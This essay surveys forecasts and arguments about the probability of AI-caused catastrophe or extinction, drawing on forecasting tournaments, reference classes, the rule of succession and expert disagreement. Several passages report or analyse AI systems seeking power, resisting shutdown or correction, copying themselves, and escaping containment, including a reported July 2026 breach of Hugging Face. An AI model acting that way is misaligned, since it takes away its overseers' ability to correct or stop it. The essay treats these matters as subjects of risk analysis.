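The XPT medians below come from Hadshar's summary of the tournament, and the experts are its AI specialists. The 2026 medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports forecasts LEAP's experts gave in May and June. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

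| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI extinction, XPT superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, XPT experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, XPT superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, XPT experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

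The XPT groups disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do once it existed. In a follow-up survey, participants were asked to assume that AI able to fully replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

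The panel didn't give the weights needed to average LEAP's two scenarios. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The 23% is a forecast of panellists' opinions and may differ from the probability that the scenario comes true.

Even LEAP's 10%, which assumes rapid progress, is below the 12% that the XPT's experts gave without that assumption. The panels contain different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

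Other surveys give higher figures for broader outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a November 2026 survey that put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' 10% estimate isn't independent evidence, because they learned from text that includes people's estimates.

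Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts who saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions. The threshold is much lower than in LEAP's forecasts, which sound far less alarming. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that the experts' top category began at a million deaths, about one eight-hundredth of the XPT's threshold. An economic collapse could also qualify without killing anyone. For a still lower threshold of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, LEAP's median expert gives 62% by 2050.

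The format of a question can matter even more than its threshold. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that, in the tournament report, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters are probably less susceptible to this effect, which is plausible, but nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

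### The reference classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects dozens of possible base rates for superhuman AI. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to put an upper limit on the estimated risk of extinction from natural causes. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* (Steinhardt) counts past disasters.

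| Reference class | Source | Count | Figure it yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of human existence | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | No extinction in 200,000 years | Probably under 0.09% by 2100 |
| Categories of threatening invention | Freitas-Groff | No extinctions from about 9 | 5% for the next |
| Individual threatening inventions | Freitas-Groff | No extinctions from about 81 | 0.6% for the next |
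| Large animal species that met humans | Freitas-Groff | About half died out | 50%, or 6% averaged over the great apes |
| Disasters that killed 10% of humanity | Steinhardt | Extrapolated from 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% | 0.2% a year, or 14% by 2100 |

**Humanity's survival.** If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, it would have had about one chance in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the natural rate is lower than that. They stress that this limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, such as asteroids. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues from the same record that extinction in the next century would almost certainly come from human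 activity, since nature has not changed much in 10,000 years.

Natural events can sometimes show that the risk from a new technology is below some limit, but there is no comparable natural record for AI. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts how physicists in 1999 reviewed fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays already cause similar collisions, by one estimate at least a thousand times as often as colliders do. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom combined that estimate with astronomical evidence and put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

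Counting people instead of years gives a much higher figure. The "doomsday argument" treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion have lived so far, and if trillions were still to come, it would be surprising to find ourselves so early. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) calculates that this implies an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year this century, or 14% over 74 years. The argument uses no information about any particular danger, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the risk comes from AI.

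**Feared inventions.** Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of inventions for those that might have seemed threatening beforehand. If none of n such inventions caused extinction, his formula gives the next one a 1/(2 + 2n) chance of doing so. Grouping the same inventions into nine categories raises the estimate from 0.6% to 5%. Either way, the evidence is thin, since humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine categories even if each had carried a 40% risk.

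A sceptic gets a low figure from this class only by including many inventions that were never very dangerous. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls nuclear weapons the only technology so far that could cause an existential catastrophe. On that view n is 1, and the formula gives 25% for the next such technology. The article's sceptical case therefore depends on excluding AI from the class.

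One proposed base rate is the share of past predictions of doom that came true. Nobody has an agreed count of these predictions, which is why one forum post carries the plea *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech panic*. A commenter there offers "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume everything, which hardly anyone now thinks could happen by accident. With 1,000 failed predictions and no successes, the rule of succession would give the next one about a 0.1% chance of coming true. But the list couldn't include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be alive to add it. It would also need a consistent rule for whose predictions to include, since a street preacher's and a physicist's don't deserve equal weight.

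The **displaced species** class yields the highest figures, and Freitas-Groff gives it the most weight. He divides 50% by the eight species of great ape to get 6%, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the seven other than humans. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.1%. The right divisor depends on whether advanced AI would resemble humans or a typical ape, which is most of what people disagree about.

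Steinhardt looked at why the animals died out. Predators seldom wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans arrived suddenly on most continents and could hunt one species to extinction while living on others. Losses were smallest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. The analogy is therefore most worrying if AI improves faster than people can adapt and doesn't depend on them for anything. Freitas-Groff gives no figure for human societies displaced by better-armed ones. Such a figure would be more relevant to disempowerment than to extinction.

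**Large disasters.** Steinhardt's 11 disasters were all wars, famines and epidemics. He found that disasters with ten times the death toll are about ten times rarer, so he reduces 2% a year to 0.2%. Because this figure comes from real events, it is better grounded than the others, although old death tolls are rough and the decades since 1960 have been unusually calm. It works as a baseline for catastrophe from any cause. His 14% falls between the XPT's medians for that, which were 9% by 2100 among superforecasters and 20% among experts. But technology didn't directly cause any of the 11 disasters, so the count can't be used to estimate how much risk AI adds. Steinhardt's estimate that AI adds 10 percentage points over 25 years rests on his judgement that it resembles past causes such as epidemics, since it can copy itself.

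**Nuclear near misses.** John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit on the natural extinction rate. The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence against Kennedy's estimate, because at even odds peace was as likely as war. Even five crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war, would all end peacefully 13% of the time.

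Near misses contain information that a count of zero catastrophes leaves out, but forecasters have to judge how close each one came to catastrophe. Axios mentions an OpenAI model that broke containment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. To turn that into a base rate for catastrophe, a forecaster would need to know what share of such escapes cause mass deaths, and no escape on record has caused any.

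Freitas-Groff's weighted average across the classes for extinction within 50 years depends heavily on the type of mean. It is about 4% with the ordinary (arithmetic) mean and about 0.03% with the geometric mean, because the highest figures dominate an arithmetic mean while tiny ones pull down a geometric mean. He offers these numbers as a starting point and encourages people to adjust them.

### What a count of zero can show

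Under the rule of succession, if an event has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1).

The formula assumes that before any evidence, every yearly rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Zabell (1989) sets out this assumption along with another, that the trials are independent. The 74 years to 2100 then give very different answers depending on when the count begins:

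| Start of the count | Years without extinction (n) | Chance by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A board game invented last year | 1 | 97% |
| Start of AI research, 1956 | 70 | 51% |
| Origin of our species | 300,000 | 0.025% |

The formula's 97% chance that a new board game will end humanity is not believable. The formula starts from the assumption that every yearly rate is equally likely, which makes the average yearly risk 50%, and one year of data hardly changes that. The 51% for AI has the same fault. If every yearly rate really had been equally likely in 1956, humanity would have had only a 1 in 71 chance of lasting until now.

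Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a similar criticism of Laplace, who used 5,000 years of sunrises to put the odds of another at about 1.8 million to one. It argues that he should have given extra weight beforehand to the possibility that the sun always rises. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, discuss the related problem that the rule gives zero probability to universal claims such as "this will never happen". Suppose someone in 1956 had thought there was a 50% chance that AI could never cause extinction, and otherwise considered every yearly rate equally likely. After 70 safe years, they would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.7%, compared with 51% under Laplace's rule.

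Laplace's rule also gives a different answer if one counts months instead of years. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) fix this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* by removing the 1 from the formula when there have been no events. The correction matters for very short records but barely changes the 51%.

A better formula can't fix either AI estimate, because most of the years counted did not test whether people could survive dangerous AI. The chess programs of the 1970s could not have killed everyone, so surviving them shows almost nothing about systems that might. People living 100,000 years ago didn't face AI. The 51% estimate is too high if the risk from AI has always been tiny, and could be too low if the risk is only now becoming serious. The 0.025% estimate is based on treating the risk in the coming decades as no higher than it was in the Stone Age, which is the point in dispute.

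Seventy years without a catastrophe can rule out high yearly risks, if AI could have caused one in each of those years. If the yearly risk were above 4.2%, there would be less than a 5% chance of getting through all seventy. But a yearly risk of 4.2% compounds to 96% by 2100, so even on this generous assumption the record excludes very little.

### Survivors counting their own survival

Another reason for caution about a count of zero extinctions is that nobody would survive an extinction to count it. If people on 1,000 planets did AI research for 70 years at a 4% yearly risk of extinction, about 57 of the planets would still have inhabitants. Historians on each of those planets would find no past extinctions, just as historians would on planets where there had been no risk.

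Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how badly this could distort their limits on natural extinction. They assumed that a species needs some time to become able to study its past, and worked out how long a history the survivors would see. If extinction usually struck within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would see a short history. Our history is long, so it is still evidence of a low extinction rate. When the time needed depended on a single chance step, accounting for the distortion less than doubled their limits.

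The selection bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. Every species that develops science would then have a long history, so it couldn't infer its extinction risk from how long it had survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some human groups made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread. They also check their limits against the extinction rates of other mammals, which humans could have observed whether those rates were high or low.

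That reassurance only partly applies to AI. People could already keep records in 1956, so this approach counts the years since then in full. Someone could object that anyone asking the question in 2026 was bound to find a count of zero. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because 70 years of mostly harmless AI would be weak evidence even without the selection problem. Another advantage of Steinhardt's reference class is that disasters that kill 10% of humanity leave plenty of people to record them.

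### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar events, deriving the number from a trusted theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

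They accept that no reference class used for counting is perfect and that the problem is one of degree. But they think that extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The hundredfold spread in Freitas-Groff's averages supports their view. He replies to this kind of objection that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it doesn't give a government a number to use.

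Their example of a usable theory is asteroid impact, where scientists can count thousands of small impacts, extrapolate to large ones and calculate the damage. Freitas-Groff tried a similar extrapolation from reported AI accidents, but he had at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and none of his curves fitted the data. Other people break the problem into steps and estimate the probability of each. Joseph Carlsmith multiplied estimated probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% to get about a 14% chance that power-seeking AI systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points would give 6%, and raising each by ten would give 25%.

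As for judgement, Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the XPT's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at nearly zero. Participants were paid to debate for months, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that you can't tell from a track record who exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that they never give a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

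Those numbers are so large only if most of the questions are about ordinary events. If every question concerned a one-in-a-million event, the first forecaster would almost certainly be ahead after a single question. If someone said 1% for each of 300 independent questions and none of the events happened, there would be reason to doubt their forecasts, because at 1% each, three events would happen on average and there would be only a 5% chance of none. Researchers could therefore test people on rare events, but they still couldn't show that the skill carries over to AI extinction, so this part of the argument holds in a weaker form.

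Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose. The XPT's later results make that preference harder to defend, because the experts did better on all four AI questions described earlier, though the two groups did about equally well across all subjects. Accurate forecasts about benchmarks are some evidence that a group understands AI progress, but much weaker evidence that it can judge whether AI will kill people.

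Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy starts from a principle many people share, that a government shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy should also work if the risk is high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in part that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but that is a view about fairness and doesn't make a low estimate more accurate.

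*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), a reply from a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities for unique and rare events are useful for policy because they let people track who is consistently right about AI progress and can complement scenario planning. Forecasters can be held accountable in this way when their forecasts resolve, as with LEAP's on time horizons, but mostly not for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Even then, saying "3%" instead of "a serious risk" lets others compare the estimate with their own.

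Another reader pointed out that even an accurate forecast of catastrophe may already assume efforts to prevent it. The chance that a large asteroid destroys civilisation is low partly because people would try to deflect it, so the low number is no reason to stop trying. An estimate of 3% for AI likewise depends on how much safety work the forecaster expects, which few forecasters state. A minister deciding whether to restrict a technology needs one probability with the restriction and another without it. LEAP's questions come closer to providing this than the XPT's because they separate slow progress from rapid progress, but they don't cover how a particular policy would change the risk.

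## Arguments from novelty for higher and lower estimates of AI catastrophe

People who distrust these base rates often say that AI is too new for any past record to apply. Some conclude that the risk is far higher than the history of technology suggests, and others that it is far lower, because nobody has yet seen such a danger. A forecaster therefore can't tell from novelty alone which way to adjust. A useful argument from novelty has to show which way to adjust, and preferably by how much, but many give only a reason to be less certain.

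### How doubt about a reference class changes an estimate

Becoming less certain can still change a forecast a great deal. Let w be a forecaster's credence (degree of belief) that a reference class fits, a the chance of catastrophe according to that class, and b the chance according to some other model of how AI might develop. The overall estimate is

wa + (1 − w)b.

If a forecaster puts 80% credence in a reference class that gives a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe and 20% in a model that gives 10%, the combined estimate is 0.08% + 2%, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the model, which the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Halving the reference class's figure would barely change the total, but if the model gave 1% instead of 10%, the total would fall to 0.28%.

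| Credence in the model | Total if the model gives 10% | Total if the model gives 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 2.08% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 5.05% | 0.55% |

Doubt about whether a reference class fits raises a low estimate proportionally much more than it lowers a high one. Suppose the reference class gets 80% of the weight and a model gets 20%. If the reference class gives 0.1% and the model gives 10%, the combined estimate is about 2.1%, roughly 21 times the reference class figure. If the two figures are swapped, the combined estimate is 8.0%, only a fifth below the reference class figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% because of one reference class therefore needs to be very sure that the class fits.

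This is a good argument against extreme confidence, but people can easily abuse it. Anyone could invent a model in which a new board game has a 10% chance of ending humanity, insist that the model deserves 20% credence, and arrive at a 2% risk. The formula can't justify either the 10% or the 20%. Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. If the model spreads its 10% evenly over the years to 2100, ten years without a catastrophe would lower a forecaster's credence in the model only from 20% to about 19.8%.

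### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find out why informed people's estimates differ so much. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. They debated online and in regular calls, where each person had to summarise the other side's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

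Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited policymakers' growing attention to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said.

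It isn't unusual for participants to converge this little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% of their answers described a change of belief, 24% described none, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Those scholars could often learn from a new experiment, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had each other's arguments.

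The mixture formula shows how little weight the sceptics gave to the worried group's 20% estimate. A sceptic can stay at 0.12% only by giving that estimate at most a 0.6% chance of being right, even if they see no risk otherwise. Giving it a 10% chance would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 2.1%. A worried participant who gave the sceptics' figure the same 10% chance would move only from 20% to 18%.

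A sceptic could reply that the organisers chose the worried group because they expected its members to give high estimates. If everyone averaged their estimate with that of the most alarmed people they had met, alarmists could raise other people's estimates just by raising their own. That is a good reason to give the worried group less weight than its estimates seem to warrant. Still, 0.6% is very little weight to give a view that the sceptics had studied for weeks and could summarise well.

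The two groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics gave weight to how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group to how often other large animals died out after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and the worried group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

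Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their long-term estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding, but would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if it came.

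The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would beat humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy.

| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
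| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, Karger concludes that both groups are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about the timing. They also disagree about the risk of extinction. The worried group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. The groups' closer agreement over 1,000 years depends partly on including outcomes that people would survive, and nobody has a record of accuracy over that long a period.

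### Technology that could resist correction

The best-known argument that AI is more dangerous than earlier inventions is that if people lost control of an AI system, it could work against their attempts to stop it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that a crashed plane or a melted reactor does damage that "remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't spread on purpose. An AI system that could make plans and understand its situation might have a reason to seek power, because power is useful for almost any objective. Society has made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but it may not be able to learn from AI accidents in the same way.

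Some people support the argument by comparing humanity with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so intelligence alone may not explain humans' power over chimpanzees. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can shape many parts of the process that produces AI.

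Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected AI trained on human data to pick up human values, and thought that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would call for killing everyone. They accepted that power-seeking was possible, but didn't think theoretical arguments proved it was likely. One participant added that if many AI systems were nearly as capable as the most dangerous one, they might have their own reasons to stop it. Humans would then not need to outthink the dangerous system themselves, provided the other systems didn't join it.

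Carlsmith's argument is a reason to go above a base rate for ordinary inventions, since none of those could work against the people trying to fix them. But the base rate for animals that met humans already comes from encounters with a more intelligent agent, so raising it because AI might be an intelligent agent would count the same fact twice.

The argument from novelty doesn't establish how far to adjust from the base rate. Carlsmith estimates the probability of catastrophe by assigning a probability to each of six premises, from the feasibility of building powerful AI agents to the claim that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 this gave about 5% by 2070. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%, which supports his earlier description of the 5% figure as "highly-unstable".

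### Surprise at the pace of AI

Another argument for higher estimates is based on forecasters' past errors about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that techniques that work well in other fields seem to work poorly for AI, and that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. If forecasters expect AI capabilities to arrive later than they do, they probably make the same mistake about dangerous capabilities, and their estimates of catastrophe by any given date will be too low.

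Better AI doesn't have to cause more harm. Forecasters have said how much their estimates would change if progress were faster, which gives a rough idea of the size of this adjustment. Judging by the superforecasters' answers in the XPT follow-up and by LEAP's two scenarios, someone who had assumed slow progress and now expects rapid progress might multiply their estimate by four or five, but someone who already expected rapid progress has no reason to adjust.

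People can disagree about whether a new development should raise or lower an estimate of AI catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants how their estimates of existential catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said their estimates would rise, eight said they would fall, and four said they would stay the same. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

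### AI-enabled pandemics

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert started from a yearly risk of 0.3%, which was a judgement rather than a count of past epidemics. The experts then adjusted that figure for specific capabilities that AI might gain.

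The median expert said that the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Over ten years, 0.3% a year adds up to about 3%, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it in April 2025. The forecasters had stated clearly how they would adjust their estimates for the new capability, but they misjudged when it would arrive.

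Forecasters made the opposite error about a later experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 forecasters' predictions of the results.

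| Share of novices who finish all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about five novices succeeded without AI and four with it, so few that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. Still, the two studies' results are reasonably consistent, since AI could pass a demanding written test years earlier than expected while beginners still struggled to turn its advice into successful laboratory work.

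After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without.

The starting figure of 0.3% is odd given the first study, whose experts had said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the second study. The second panel had different members and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the figures don't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But they are a reason for caution about using conditional forecasts to decide how large an adjustment should be.

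### Long chains of steps

People who think the risk is low see the novelty of AI catastrophe as a reason for doubt, because it would require many steps that nobody has seen happen. A sceptic in the adversarial collaboration described "a complex causal chain of events" in which every step would need one of its worst outcomes. Someone must build a very capable system, it must acquire dangerous goals, people must fail to notice or stop it, and it must succeed in killing or disempowering everyone. Even if each step looks plausible, the whole sequence may be very unlikely.

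One worried participant called this "default-success" reasoning and contrasted it with "default-failure" reasoning. On the second approach, humanity survives only if several things go right, such as developers solving the safety problem, companies using the solution and governments restraining reckless competitors. The choice between the two matters more than the individual probabilities. Suppose four things could go wrong, independently and with the same probability:

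| Chance that each goes wrong | Catastrophe if all four must go wrong | Catastrophe if any one is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.01% | 34% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 76% |
| 50% | 6% | 94% |

If the four always go wrong together, both columns repeat the first. Real failures are probably partly linked. A company in a hurry is more likely both to build an unsafe system and to ignore warning signs, so multiplying the average chance of each mistake would underestimate the chance of both.

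Carlsmith's argument has six premises that all have to hold, and he estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true. This avoids treating related premises as independent. It doesn't fully answer the sceptics, because a forecaster can still overestimate every probability, and six small overestimates multiply into a large one. But Carlsmith is estimating only one route to catastrophe, and adding other routes would raise the total.

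One advantage of a long chain of premises is that researchers can test parts of it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, such as that AI systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, or that they can distinguish training from use. Evidence on these claims would change the probability of a particular step, whereas no experiment can directly show whether AI belongs in the same reference class as nuclear weapons.

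The number of steps needed for an AI catastrophe is a sound reason to lower an estimate that came from imagining one vivid story, but we can't tell how far to lower it until someone assigns probabilities to the steps. If the estimate already comes from multiplying those probabilities, the number of steps is no reason to raise or lower it.

### Earlier false alarms

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of governments that overreacted to new technology. They recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They also describe tools that for years have been "superhuman" at finding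 software flaws. Anyone, including attackers, can download these tools, but they have become an important part of defence.

Kapoor and Narayanan's examples are a good reason not to assume that a dangerous capability must lead to disaster. The examples are less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe, since the fears about encryption were about crime, not human survival. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the changes were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage.

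A long list of false alarms is a reason to ignore the latest warning and return to the base rate, but not to go below it. Suppose 1% of new technologies are catastrophically dangerous, and people warn about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. A warning then raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 3%. If people warned about 90% of both, the chance would stay at 1%. It would fall below 1% only if people were more likely to warn about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones.

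### How slowly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument, made in *AI as Normal Technology*, is that new technology takes a long time to change the world, even after it works. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and spreading them through society. Each stage has its own delays, such as regulation, safety checks and the need to reorganise work. In about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, including criminal risk and insurance, they found most organisations still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also note that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

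*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. Its more important point is that AI companies can use their own latest models immediately. In the group's scenario, the danger comes from AI speeding up AI research inside those companies, so how long the average hospital takes to modernise matters little.

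Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that slow adoption explains why jobs won't disappear quickly, but that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attackers and defenders. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to lower estimates of harm from AI systems that run power grids or armies, but it has little bearing on the risk from a terrorist with a chatbot or a system that escapes from a laboratory.

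Where the argument does apply, it mainly changes the expected date when widespread use of AI begins. Suppose that widespread use would add a risk of catastrophe of 0.2% a year. The added risk by 2100 is about 13% if that use begins in 2030 and about 8% if it begins in 2060. Predicting a 30-year delay is a large claim about technology, but it reduces the estimate by less than half. Widespread use would have to begin as late as 2090 to reduce the estimate to 2%.

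The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a median forecast of 2450 for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 in the worried group. They expected many important tasks to keep requiring people, and progress in robotics to lag behind progress in reasoning. Recent AI forecasts make such a long delay harder to defend for mental work, but they provide less evidence about physical work.

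Narayanan and Kapoor can call AI a normal technology without being confident that the probability of catastrophe is low. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that institutions will have to react to unforeseeable effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". This part of their argument only adds uncertainty, and they conclude that governments should prepare to absorb many kinds of harm.

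### Safeguards that change too

If AI makes things different, people will probably respond differently too. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that most stories of catastrophe focus too much on the technology and too little on what governments, companies and the public would do as the danger grew. Some worried participants came to agree, including one who cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because events in the spring of 2023 had made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely.

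In the pandemic forecasts, experts raised their estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They lowered it to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If there is only an even chance that both measures are adopted, and otherwise neither is, the expected risk is about 0.8%, still well above the original 0.3%.

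Safeguards take work, however, and even Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record of preparing them underwhelming. A low estimate that assumes a strong response can also make that assumption false if officials take the estimate as a reason not to respond.

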